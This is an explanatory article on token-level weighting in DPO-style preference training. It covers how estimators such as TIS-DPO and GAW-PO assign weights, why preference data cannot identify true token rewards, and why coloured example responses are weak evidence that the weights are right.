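# Evaluating token-level importance estimates when no ground-truth token weights exist

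## What is a token weight, and how is it estimated?

Token weighting is a way of training language models on human preferences in which some parts of a response count more than others. A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. People who compare two chatbot answers usually say only which one is better, and most training methods apply that judgment equally to every token. Token weighting instead multiplies each token's contribution to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, by a number called the token weight. The procedure that produces the weights is called the estimator, and several research groups have proposed estimators since 2024.

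### From a preference to a loss

Token weights are estimated from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair from a public safety dataset in which the prompt asks how to use hacked customer data for marketing and get away with it. The chosen response calls the idea unethical, while the rejected one recommends pseudonyms, encryption and firewalls. Each label applies to a whole response and doesn't show which words led to it.

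To learn from such labels, a training method needs some link between a response's quality and the chance that people prefer it. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that people prefer the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ with probability

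$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 3 and 2 give a 73% chance that people pick the better response, and so do rewards of 103 and 102.

In the older approach, developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to predict these scores. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, removes the separate network. Its derivation solves for the best possible model under that penalised objective and rearranges the answer, so that the reward appears in terms of the language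 model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x) \big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty ties one to the other. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of the other. What remains is the DPO loss for a pair:

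$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right).$$

The loss falls as the model makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one.

Nothing in that formula mentions tokens, but they are in there. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token given everything before it, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Write $q^t$ for the log ratio of token number $t$, meaning the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The same loss then reads

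$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t q_c^t - \sum_t q_r^t \right] \right).$$

This is only a rewriting. DPO has always been a sum over tokens in which every token has a weight of 1.

### What a weight does in training

Once the loss is a sum, weights have an obvious place to go:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t w_c^t\, q_c^t - \sum_t w_r^t\, q_r^t \right] \right).$$

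Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, point out that several earlier variants of DPO fit this form. SimPO gives each token a weight of 1 divided by the length of the response. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains, then gives those a weight of 1 and the rest 0. LDDPO gives tokens a weight of 1 up to the length of the shorter response and a lower weight after that. All three correct for length without taking a token's meaning into account.

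The effect of a weight shows in the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, work it out for the weighted loss. In the notation used here, a step that reduces the loss moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_t w_c^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c^t) - \sum_t w_r^t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r^t) \right],$$

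where $m$ is the whole expression inside the sigmoid of the loss. The step raises the probability of chosen tokens and lowers that of rejected ones, each in proportion to its weight. At the very start of training the model equals the reference, every log ratio is 0, and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a token of weight 1 therefore enters the step with a coefficient of 0.05. A token of weight 2 enters with 0.10, and a token of weight 0 drops out.

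A token that drops out can still change in probability when the model updates on its neighbours, because all tokens share the same parameters. It also still serves as context for the tokens after it. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks for every token in the pair as the model learns to separate the two responses. A weight therefore fixes a token's share of the update within a pair, but not the size of the update over a whole training run.

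Huang and colleagues derive the loss from a reinforcement-learning objective in which a token's weight multiplies the penalty for leaving the reference model at that token. A heavier weight therefore keeps the model closer to the reference there, which they concede may look counterintuitive. They argue that heavily weighted tokens dominate the reward, so the model is most likely to over-optimise them. During training, however, a heavier weight still increases the token's contribution to the gradient.

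### TIS-DPO, step by step

The weighted loss does not specify where the weights come from. TIS-DPO (TIS stands for token-level importance sampling) is a good estimator to examine because its procedure is explicit and later papers often use it as a comparison. It starts with two versions of a language model, a positive one $\pi^+$ that favors the kind of text people chose and a negative one $\pi^-$ that favors the kind they rejected. Liu and colleagues build these contrastive models in three ways and label each with a letter.

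- In the P version, for prompting, both are the same model under different instructions. One system prompt tells it to be a harmless assistant and the other a harmful one. There is no extra training.
- In the S version, for supervised fine-tuning, one copy of the model trains on the chosen responses alone and another copy on the rejected responses alone, for three epochs (passes through the data) each.
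- In the D version, one copy goes through ordinary DPO. Another goes through DPO with the labels swapped, so that it learns to favour the rejected responses.

The estimator then runs both models over a response and computes, for each token, the log of the ratio of its probability under $\pi^+$ to its probability under $\pi^-$. Liu and colleagues treat this log ratio as an estimate of the token's own reward, an idea they take from earlier work on DPO. The log ratio $q^t$ in the loss is different because it compares the model in training with its reference.

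Next comes a clamp. Any log ratio below −0.5 becomes −0.5, and any above 1.5 becomes 1.5. Reweighting methods of this kind tend to make training noisy, because a few extreme values can swamp everything else, and cutting off the extremes is a common remedy. The last step turns the clamped value into a weight:

$$w_t = k \cdot \exp\big( \mu \cdot \text{clamp}(\rho_t,\; -0.5,\; 1.5) \big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the log ratio between the two models for token $t$, the constant $k$ is 1, and $\mu$ is 1 for tokens of a chosen response and −1 for tokens of a rejected one. As the positive model's probability for a token rises relative to the negative model's, the token's weight therefore rises in a chosen response and falls in a rejected one.

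Three tokens show the range, with log ratios of −1, 0 and 2.

| Log ratio | Probability under π⁺ as a multiple of that under π⁻ | After the clamp | Weight in a chosen response | Weight in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

With these settings, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so between the two cut-offs a chosen token's weight is the ratio of the two probabilities, and a rejected token's weight is the inverse. A token twice as likely under the positive model gets a weight of 2 if chosen and 0.5 if rejected. The clamp is asymmetric, so a chosen token's weight can reach 4.48, while a rejected token's never exceeds 1.65. No weight reaches zero. Liu and colleagues also tried bounds as wide as −4 and 8, which allowed a chosen token's weight to reach 2,981, and the trained model performed worse.

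The exponential form comes from a theorem. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which, at every point in a response, the next token has the same expected reward, so that no token deserves special treatment. They ask which distribution with that property lies closest to the real data, and the answer is the real distribution divided by $k \exp(\mu r)$, where $r$ is the token's reward. Importance sampling is the standard trick of learning about one distribution from samples of another by reweighting the samples, and here it lets the real data stand in for the ideal data. (The expression divides in the theorem and multiplies in the loss. Dividing a token's reward term by $w$ has the same effect as multiplying its penalty by $w$, and DPO's rearrangement carries the penalty into the loss.)

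The practical estimator follows the theorem only loosely. In the theorem, $k$ and $\mu$ depend on each token's context, but in practice both are constants. The theorem also assumes that the token's true reward is known, while the estimator uses the log ratio of two models that have to be built first. The theorem shows how to use token rewards but does not guarantee that the estimated rewards are correct.

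The full TIS-DPO loss has one more term, a weighted measure of how far the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary differ from the reference model's at each position. Removing this term made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. The estimator computes the weights once, before the final training run, and they stay fixed during that run.

### Four other estimators

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents TI-DPO, which computes token weights for each response separately, without using the preference label. It runs the model to the end of the response and finds the highest score the model gives to any candidate for the next token. It then measures how sensitive that score is to each earlier token by adding up the absolute values of the gradient with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents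 the token inside the model). TI-DPO scales these sums to add up to 1, then blends them with a bell curve over positions that peaks in the middle of the response and falls to about 14% of its peak at either end. The curve is meant to offset language models' known tendency to underuse the middle of a text.

OTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, needs both the chosen and the rejected response to compute token weights. It represents each token by its internal state in the model's last layer and measures the distance between every chosen token and every rejected token. An optimal transport calculation then assigns a matching amount to each pair, favoring pairs that are close together, under a soft constraint that keeps the weights from straying far from uniform. A token's weight is the sum of the amounts assigned to its pairs, and the weights in each response sum to the length of the shorter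 one. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response therefore get high weights. Li and colleagues reason that content appearing in both responses is more likely to bear on the question.

AttentionPO, from Huang and colleagues, prompts the model with both responses, unlabeled, and has it name the better one with a single letter. It weights each response token by the attention that letter gives it in the model's last layer, meaning the token's share of what the layer draws on at that point. It averages over two runs with the responses in opposite order and scales the weights to average 1 within a response. The first token would otherwise receive 8 to 13% of the attention for reasons that have little to do with content, so AttentionPO resets its weight to the average. The weights can be very uneven. For one of the models Huang and colleagues used, the typical chosen response was 269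 tokens long and the heaviest token took 12% of the total weight, about 33 times the average.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives every token in the chosen response a weight of 1. For each token in the rejected response, it computes the parameter change that would make the token more likely. It then measures how closely that change aligns with the change that would make the chosen response more likely, and with the average such change across the whole dataset. When the alignment is strong, penalising the token would also tend to make chosen responses less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. To calculate the weight, the estimator takes the larger of the two alignment scores, divides it by the largest absolute score in the response and passes the negative of the result through a sigmoid. The weights must therefore fall between about 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected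 token gets a lighter penalty than under DPO.

These procedures measure different things, and the same weight can mean something different in each. For a rejected token, 0.7 is close to the highest weight GAW-PO can assign. In TIS-DPO, a weight of 0.7 on a rejected token means that the positive model assigns the token a higher probability than the negative model does, and that training should penalize it only lightly.

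### Why check the weights at all

Estimating token weights can take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues report that an epoch of TIS-DPO with trained contrastive models takes about three times as much compute as an epoch of plain DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues used about 63 GPU-hours to compute weights for about 209,000 pairs, more than the roughly 40 GPU-hours that one training run took. A developer deciding whether to trust the training method therefore has reason to ask whether the gain comes from the weights finding the tokens that matter, since a gain from another source may not carry over to a different dataset.

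Other people want the weights as an explanation. Li and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of OTPO, and a response with its heavily weighted words shaded darker does look like an explanation of why people preferred it. Someone who uses weights this way may never train a model, and a wrong weight gives them a wrong explanation even if the model trained with it performs well.

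Weights might also help to find bad data. Liu and colleagues argue that chosen responses contain some poor tokens and rejected responses some good ones, and that their weights can identify these tokens and reduce their influence. By extension, a pair whose weights contradict its label might have its labels reversed. The nearest evidence is an experiment in which they swapped the labels of 20% of the training pairs. The safety of the TIS-DPO models fell by less than that of the DPO model. But they measured only the finished models, not whether the weights singled out the swapped pairs. The weights might not have done so, because the contrastive models in the S and D versions learn from the same labels, so a mislabelled pair helps to shape the weights that would be used to detect it.

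## Why is there no correct answer to compare the weights with?

Preference data has no correct token weights to compare an estimator's weights with, for two reasons. First, the people who built the datasets never asked anyone to judge single tokens, though more money could solve this problem. Second, even unlimited judgments of whole responses would not show how much each token was worth.

### Nobody collected token labels

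Liu and colleagues say they estimate token weights because the true ones are unknown. A few groups have changed how they collect data so that the labels are closer to the token level. Step-DPO, as Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, takes a wrong solution to a reasoning problem and finds the first incorrect step, either by hand or with a strong language model. It then trains on a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point. This suits mathematics, where a particular step can be wrong. A rude or evasive answer often has no single incorrect step, and even in mathematics the label covers a step rather than a token.

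Annotators could mark individual words instead, but someone would first have to tell them what counts as important, which is harder than it sounds.

### Why unlimited comparisons would not help

Suppose that every token does have a true reward, and that a response's reward is the sum over its tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley-Terry model this way, so that

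$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_c^t - \sum_t r_r^t\Big).$$

Now choose any function $\varphi$ that assigns a number to each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The only restriction is that $\varphi$ equals 0 once the response is complete. Write $s_0$ for the prompt alone and $s_t$ for the text after token $t$, and change every token's reward to

$$\tilde r^{\,t} = r^t + \varphi(s_t) - \varphi(s_{t-1}).$$

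Adding up the new rewards over a response of $T$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r^{\,t} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t + \varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r^t - \varphi(x).$$

Each intermediate value of $\varphi$ appears twice, with a plus sign for the token that completes the prefix and a minus sign for the next token, so it cancels. The final value is 0 by assumption, which leaves a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels in the comparison, just as $Z(x)$ does in the derivation of DPO. The old and new token rewards therefore predict the same choice probabilities for every possible pair.

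Take a response of four tokens with a total reward of 2, and let $\varphi$ be 0 for the prompt.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| φ after the token | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | |
| φ before the token | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |
| New reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the original list the second token earns everything. In the new one the first token earns twice as much as the second.

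Comparing with a different response doesn't expose the change. Suppose a rival response starts with the same token and ends after one more, with original rewards of 0 and −1. Because $\varphi$ depends on the prefix, the shared first token's reward rises to 1 here too, and the next token's reward falls to −2 to compensate. The total is still −1, and people still prefer the four-token response with probability σ(3), about 95%.

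We can give the response any four token rewards that add up to 2 by setting $\varphi$ after each token to the running total of the changes we want to make to the rewards. The list (100, −98, 0, 0) fits the data as well as the others.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described this freedom for reinforcement learning in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards during training to guide a learner, and showed that adding the change in a potential function from one state to the next never changes which behavior is best. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant may lead the learner to worse behavior. The function $\varphi$ above is such a potential function.

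Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinite data from noisy comparisons of complete sequences of steps determine the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary values for steps that can never occur. The potential must have the same value at every starting point, because the comparisons can include sequences with different starting points. Preference pairs share a prompt, so $\varphi$ may differ between prompts, which leaves slightly more freedom. Their theorems concern endless tasks in which later rewards count for less, but the sum above needs neither condition.

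Even if people gave each response an exact rating instead of choosing between two, we still would not know which tokens earned the rating. Skalse and colleagues also consider a learner that sees the exact total reward of every sequence, and it still cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

In theory, comparing fragments would help. Skalse and colleagues show that if judges compare any two pieces of a sequence, including a single step against nothing at all, the data determine the reward of every possible step. This is because a fragment can stop where $\varphi$ isn't 0, so the potential no longer drops out. It is hard to see how this would work for text, since a judge would have to say how much better it is to have written "Sorry" than nothing, ignoring whatever might follow. The result also requires people to make errors at exactly the rates the Bradley-Terry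 formula assumes.

### Plain DPO tolerates the ambiguity, but weights do not

Skalse and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity is harmless when every remaining reward function gives the same result in its intended use. Plain DPO meets that condition because only the totals enter the loss when every weight is 1. DPO with token weights does not, because the values of $\varphi$ no longer cancel once each term has its own multiplier.

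If the response in the four-token example was the chosen one, and the two lists were its estimated token rewards, the TIS-DPO weight formula would give them different weights. The list (0, 2, 0, 0) produces weights of 1, 4.48, 1 and 1, so the second token is heaviest. The list (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) produces 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1.65, which makes the first token heaviest. Comparing whole responses cannot distinguish the two lists.

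An experiment on mathematics problems suggests that how credit is spread within a response can matter a great deal. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) modified GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives every token of a response the same credit, by adding extra credit that varied along the response but averaged zero within it. When they multiplied the extra credit by 5, the model ended 12.4 percentage points less accurate than with ordinary GRPO, while with multipliers of 1 or less the two were equivalent to within 3 points. The extra credit did not change any response's total, so a method that used only totals could not have detected it.

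### DPO selects one decomposition

Rafailov and colleagues supply the best reply to all this. They show that for a perfectly trained DPO model $\pi^*$, a token's log ratio satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y^t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t)} = r^t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}).$$

Here $V$ is the value of a prefix, meaning the reward still to come if the best model writes the rest, minus the penalty for departing from the reference. $V$ is 0 at the end of a response, so the right-hand side is the token's reward with $V$ used as $\varphi$. The result is the same whichever of the equivalent reward lists one starts from, because adding $\varphi$ to the token rewards lowers $V$ by exactly $\varphi$ at every prefix, and the two changes cancel.

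For a given reference model and $\beta$, people's preferences determine a single list of token rewards. A token's reward is how much better or worse the prospects are after it than before it. A correct answer exists once everyone accepts that convention. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) concede that token rewards are not unique and adopt the log ratio as the canonical choice, on the grounds that anyone with the same two models can reproduce it.

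The convention may even describe how people judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who choose by regret, meaning how far each step falls short of the best one available. A model trained on their comparisons learns the before-and-after difference, known as the advantage, rather than the reward. But for whole responses to one prompt, the advantages add up to the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response. Someone who judges by regret would therefore make the same choices as someone who judges by total reward, so we can't confirm from preference pairs that the convention is right.

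The convention also makes the answer depend on the reference model's probabilities, which have nothing to do with people's preferences. Suppose that every response has two words, that "Sorry, no" has a reward of 2 and every other response has a reward of 0, and that $\beta$ is 1. The reference model begins with "Sorry" half the time. If it then continues with "no" in 90% of cases, the convention gives "Sorry" a reward of 0.56 and "no" a reward of 0.09. If it continues with "no" in only 10% of cases, "Sorry" gets 0.22 and "no" gets 1.51. The order reverses although nobody's preferences have changed, because the convention gives "Sorry" more of the reward when "no" is more likely to follow it.

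The D version of TIS-DPO departs from this convention even in the ideal case, because it takes the log ratio against a model trained on swapped labels instead of the reference. Swapping the labels amounts to reversing the sign of the reward. If both models were trained perfectly, $\beta/2$ times their log ratio would still fit every comparison, but with a different potential. With the first reference model above, this quantity would be 0.78 for "Sorry" and 0.29 for "no".

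*S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses another convention, dividing a response's reward among its sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence, in non-negative shares that add up to one. Unlike DPO's convention, this doesn't allow a token to count against an otherwise good response. It still allows both lists in the four-token example, because both consist of non-negative shares of 2. Choosing between them requires a further rule. *S2T-RLHF* uses a bargaining calculation to divide the reward among the sentences.

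Real models aren't perfectly trained either. Rafailov and colleagues say the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. Zhao and colleagues tracked the log ratios through an ordinary DPO run and found only 56% overlap between the tokens with the largest magnitudes early in training and those with the largest late in training. They take this as a reason to keep updating the weights during training. It also means a log ratio from a half-trained model isn't yet the correct answer under its own convention.

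Even with a shared convention for token rewards, methods can derive different weights from them. If a token in a chosen response has a strongly negative log ratio, TIS-DPO gives it the lowest possible weight because it looks like a poor token in a good response. The formula behind Se-DPO divides the magnitude of the reward by a measure of its noise, so the same token can get one of the highest weights. Both use the log ratio as a measure of the token's reward, but they define importance differently.

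### Four things a weight could measure

That disagreement is about the target of importance, the quantity a weight is supposed to measure. Work on token weighting involves at least four.

- Share of reward is the part of a response's reward that a convention such as DPO's assigns to the token.
- Effect of replacement is the change in the response's reward when another token takes its place.
- Salience is how strongly a word stands out to a reader as a reason for preferring the response.
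- Gradient usefulness is how far a training step on the token moves the model towards the behaviour people prefer.

The four can disagree about a five-word refusal. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house and the chosen response is "Sorry, I won't. That's illegal." The reference model, which is also the model at the start of training, begins with "Sorry" half the time and otherwise gives instructions. After "Sorry" it always writes "I". The next word is "won't" 90% of the time, and otherwise the model goes on to give instructions. It adds a reason to one in five refusals. The reason always starts with "That's", and 60% of the time the next word is "illegal". The reward is 2 for a refusal with any reason, 1.8 for a refusal without one, and 0 for instructions. With $\beta$ at 1 and punctuation ignored, the words rank as follows. The first and last columns also show the calculated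 values.

| Word | Share of reward | Effect of replacement | Salience | Gradient usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1st (0.53) | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd (1.0) |
| I | joint 4th (0) | joint 4th | 5th | 5th (0) |
| won't | 3rd (0.09) | 1st | 2nd | 4th (0.2) |
| That's | 2nd (0.16) | joint 4th | 4th | 1st (1.6) |
| illegal | joint 4th (0) | 2nd | 1st | 3rd (0.8) |

A different token has the largest weight in each column. "Sorry" gets the largest share of the reward because it raises the chance of a refusal from 45% to 90%. "Illegal" gets none because any other reason would have earned the same reward.

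The replacement column keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Changing "won't" to "will" turns the refusal into an offer of help, while changing "Sorry" to "No" barely changes the meaning. The salience column is a guess at what readers would point to, which is probably the reason for refusing. Real human labels might differ from this guess, and readers may not agree with each other.

The gradient column uses a formula that Dutulescu and colleagues use. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token. The model gave "I" a probability of 1, so its gradient is zero and training on it has no effect. "That's" had a probability of 0.2 and has the largest gradient. Gradient size is a crude measure of usefulness, because a large update can go in a bad direction. Dutulescu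 and colleagues divide by this size when they compute the direction that a chosen response supports, so that a few surprising tokens don't dominate it.

The boundaries between the targets can depend on how a token is replaced. If the model rewrites the rest of the response after each replacement, changing "Sorry" to "Sure" leads to instructions, and "Sorry" becomes far more important. *SAEPO* (2026) similarly defines a token's local contribution as how much it changes the model's chance of reaching a correct answer when it continues from that token. This definition is close to DPO's before-and-after convention. Anyone who reports the effect of replacing a token therefore has to say whether the model rewrote the words after it.

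Some estimators don't measure the target their papers describe. Yang and colleagues call a token critical if it significantly affects the reward, which sounds like the effect of replacing it. But TI-DPO differentiates the model's largest next-token logit (its raw output score), which measures how strongly the model favours its most likely continuation rather than which response people prefer. A word can settle that preference and still have little influence on the logit. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) instead differentiates a reward model's score, which at least stands in for what people prefer.

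GAW-PO is designed to weight tokens by how useful their gradients are. It reduces the penalty on a rejected token, such as a piece of correct arithmetic, when penalising it would interfere with learning the chosen response. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that earlier methods estimate a token's importance without considering the effect of penalising it during training. A low GAW-PO weight is therefore not evidence that the token played little part in the rejection.

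Singh and colleagues measured a gap between two of these targets in a real model. They took a token reward made from the log ratio of the model to its reference and compared the resulting update with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The comparison covered only the part of the update that reweighting whole responses could not have produced. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was −0.01. It was 0.84 when they used token values estimated by sampling continuations instead. The test used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the log ratio didn't come from a model trained with DPO, so the result may not carry over to preference data. But it shows that a log ratio can have the right form for a token reward without providing a useful direction for training.

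A preference label can also combine several qualities, each with its own important tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Its method places the penalty for the query failing to run correctly mainly on the selected columns, and the credit for correct formatting on the tags around the answer. Someone who prefers one response to another has usually weighed such qualities without saying so, and a single weight per token doesn't separate them either.

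Testing weights meant for one target against another causes confusion. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) colours the tokens in one pair of responses by the rewards a DPO model gives them, and faults the rewards for being nearly uniform. It prefers a variant that gives high rewards to words such as "descending order". Those words look important in a question about rearranging numbers, so the complaint is reasonable if the rewards are meant to match what a reader notices. But nearly uniform values could still be correct as shares of the reward under DPO's convention.

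## What can a reader learn from coloured examples?

One way to check token weights is to print a response with darker shading on the words that received higher weights, then judge whether the shading makes sense. Liu and colleagues use such case studies as one of two direct checks on their weights.

### The TIS-DPO and GAW-PO examples

The TIS-DPO paper shows four preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, all coloured with weights from the D version of the estimator. One is the pair about hacked customer data. In the others, someone wants to create a pyramid scheme, hide money in offshore accounts, or get into a wealthy neighbour's bank account. In each pair, the chosen response objects that the plan is illegal, unethical or risky, while the rejected response goes along with it.

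Liu and colleagues report that safety-related words are dark in the chosen responses and words promoting dangerous content are dark in the rejected ones. They conclude that this validates their method. They also see some noise in the weights and suggest that more precise estimates could improve performance further.

Dutulescu and colleagues show three rejected responses coloured by GAW-PO and list the errors in each. The first two responses use JSON, a text format for data, and wrap it in a code fence (backticks that mark off a block of code).

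| Task | Errors in the rejected response | Weights, as the authors describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Extract drug combinations from a sentence and return only the JSON | Adds a code fence; presents a gene (ASS1) and a laboratory technique (siRNA) as a drug combination; mislabels the real combination | High on the opening fence, on "ASS" and on the false entry's label; lower on the closing fence and on the tokens that complete "ASS1" and "siRNA" |
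| Add up flight times and border delays | Gives text instead of a number; leaves out the delays; adds a field nobody asked for | Low on the code fence and the JSON structure |
| Classify oxides as acidic, basic and so on | Calls two oxides strongly basic when neither is, then contradicts itself | Low on the chemical formulas; "acid" low where it is correct and high where it is wrong |

Some researchers have concluded from coloured examples that token weights tend to be high near the point where a response goes wrong and lower on the tokens that follow from the error.

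Shading doesn't show how far apart the weights are. In GAW-PO, one token can count at most 2.7 times as much as another, while in TIS-DPO the ratio within a response can reach 7.4. GAW-PO's scaling also puts at least one token in every response at one end of the range, even if all the original scores were tiny.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A colouring can make sense to a reader and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that human judgments of an explanation measure only its plausibility. Someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

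Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it was right and make better decisions. The highlights would still reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers, so an explanation can help people and be unfaithful. They worry most about plausible but unfaithful explanations in settings such as courtrooms, where a judge might take one as an account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

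A colouring of token weights is always faithful to the training loss, because the weights multiply the terms of the loss. Whether it is also faithful to the reasons for a preference depends on the target of importance. In the refusal example from the previous section, most readers would probably want "illegal" to be dark, but its share of the reward under DPO's convention was 0. If the target is share of the reward, a colouring that looked right to those readers would be unfaithful. If the target is salience, readers' opinions are the standard, and plausibility is close to what we want to measure.

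Plausibility might still be weak evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two for explanations that language models wrote in words, with GPT-4o rating the plausibility. But the sample was small, and the comparison was between models, with instruction-tuned ones tending to score well on both. The result therefore tells us little about whether the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one. Researchers also have no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead of plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they assess faithfulness through proxies with different assumptions, and calls its validation an open problem.

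### How poor weights can look good

Suppose an estimator produces a sensible colouring for one response in ten. Authors who look through forty responses will find about four good ones to print. If they drew four at random instead, the chance that all four looked sensible would be 1 in 10,000. The same four pictures can therefore be almost no evidence or quite strong evidence for the estimator, depending on how the authors chose them. Neither paper mentions a random draw when discussing its examples. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that people can cherry-pick unintentionally, and advise authors to show where an example lies in the overall distribution.

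It also matters whether any example could have counted against the weights. In the TIS-DPO examples, a dark safety word is taken as support for the method, while any other dark word can be dismissed as noise. A prediction made in advance could have failed. For instance, Liu and colleagues might have predicted that in at least 80% of refusals, the heaviest word would fall in the clause that states the objection.

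A second colouring for comparison would also help. Leavitt and Morcos describe a study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly the same highlights after the researchers randomised the model's parameters or trained the model on shuffled labels. Many also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. The highlights still looked right because people find edges striking.

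The equivalent test for TIS-DPO would be to train the contrastive models on randomly assigned preference labels and colour the same responses again. If "illegal" and "unethical" were still dark, the colours would not come from people's preferences. A comparison with a fixed list of disapproving words would take even less computation. The chosen responses in the four TIS-DPO pairs include "unethical", "illegal", "risky" and "against the law", so a short list could darken many of the safety-related words without a model.

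Readers can also find a reason for almost any dark word. The rejected response about hacked customer data recommends encryption. A reader could explain a dark "encryption" by saying that it helps to hide a crime, and a pale one by saying that encryption is ordinary good practice. Two methods' opposite colourings can also both have good explanations. Li and colleagues illustrate OTPO with two answers to a question about the capital of France, both of which mention Paris. Under OTPO's reasoning, "Paris" would be heavy in the rejected answer because the two answers share it. Under GAW-PO's, it would be light because it is correct and training shouldn't penalise it.

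In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) saw readers try to make sense of random shading. They showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. One participant gave "it" a 7 and reasoned that the AI must be judging the word separately from its phrase. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

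The ratings mostly followed the shading, but longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. This happened in all three studies, including one with German sentences and one with shading computed from a real model. Words with strong positive or negative feeling also got higher ratings, but in only one of the two studies that tested this. If that effect is real, a word like "illegal" would look more important than its shade warrants. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, so authors could print those instead of shading. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the marking of neighbouring words also changes how important a word seems.

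When words are only shaded, readers have to work out for themselves why those words matter. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, one participant asked for a short note next to the highlights explaining why the words were relevant.

### What the word "acid" rules out

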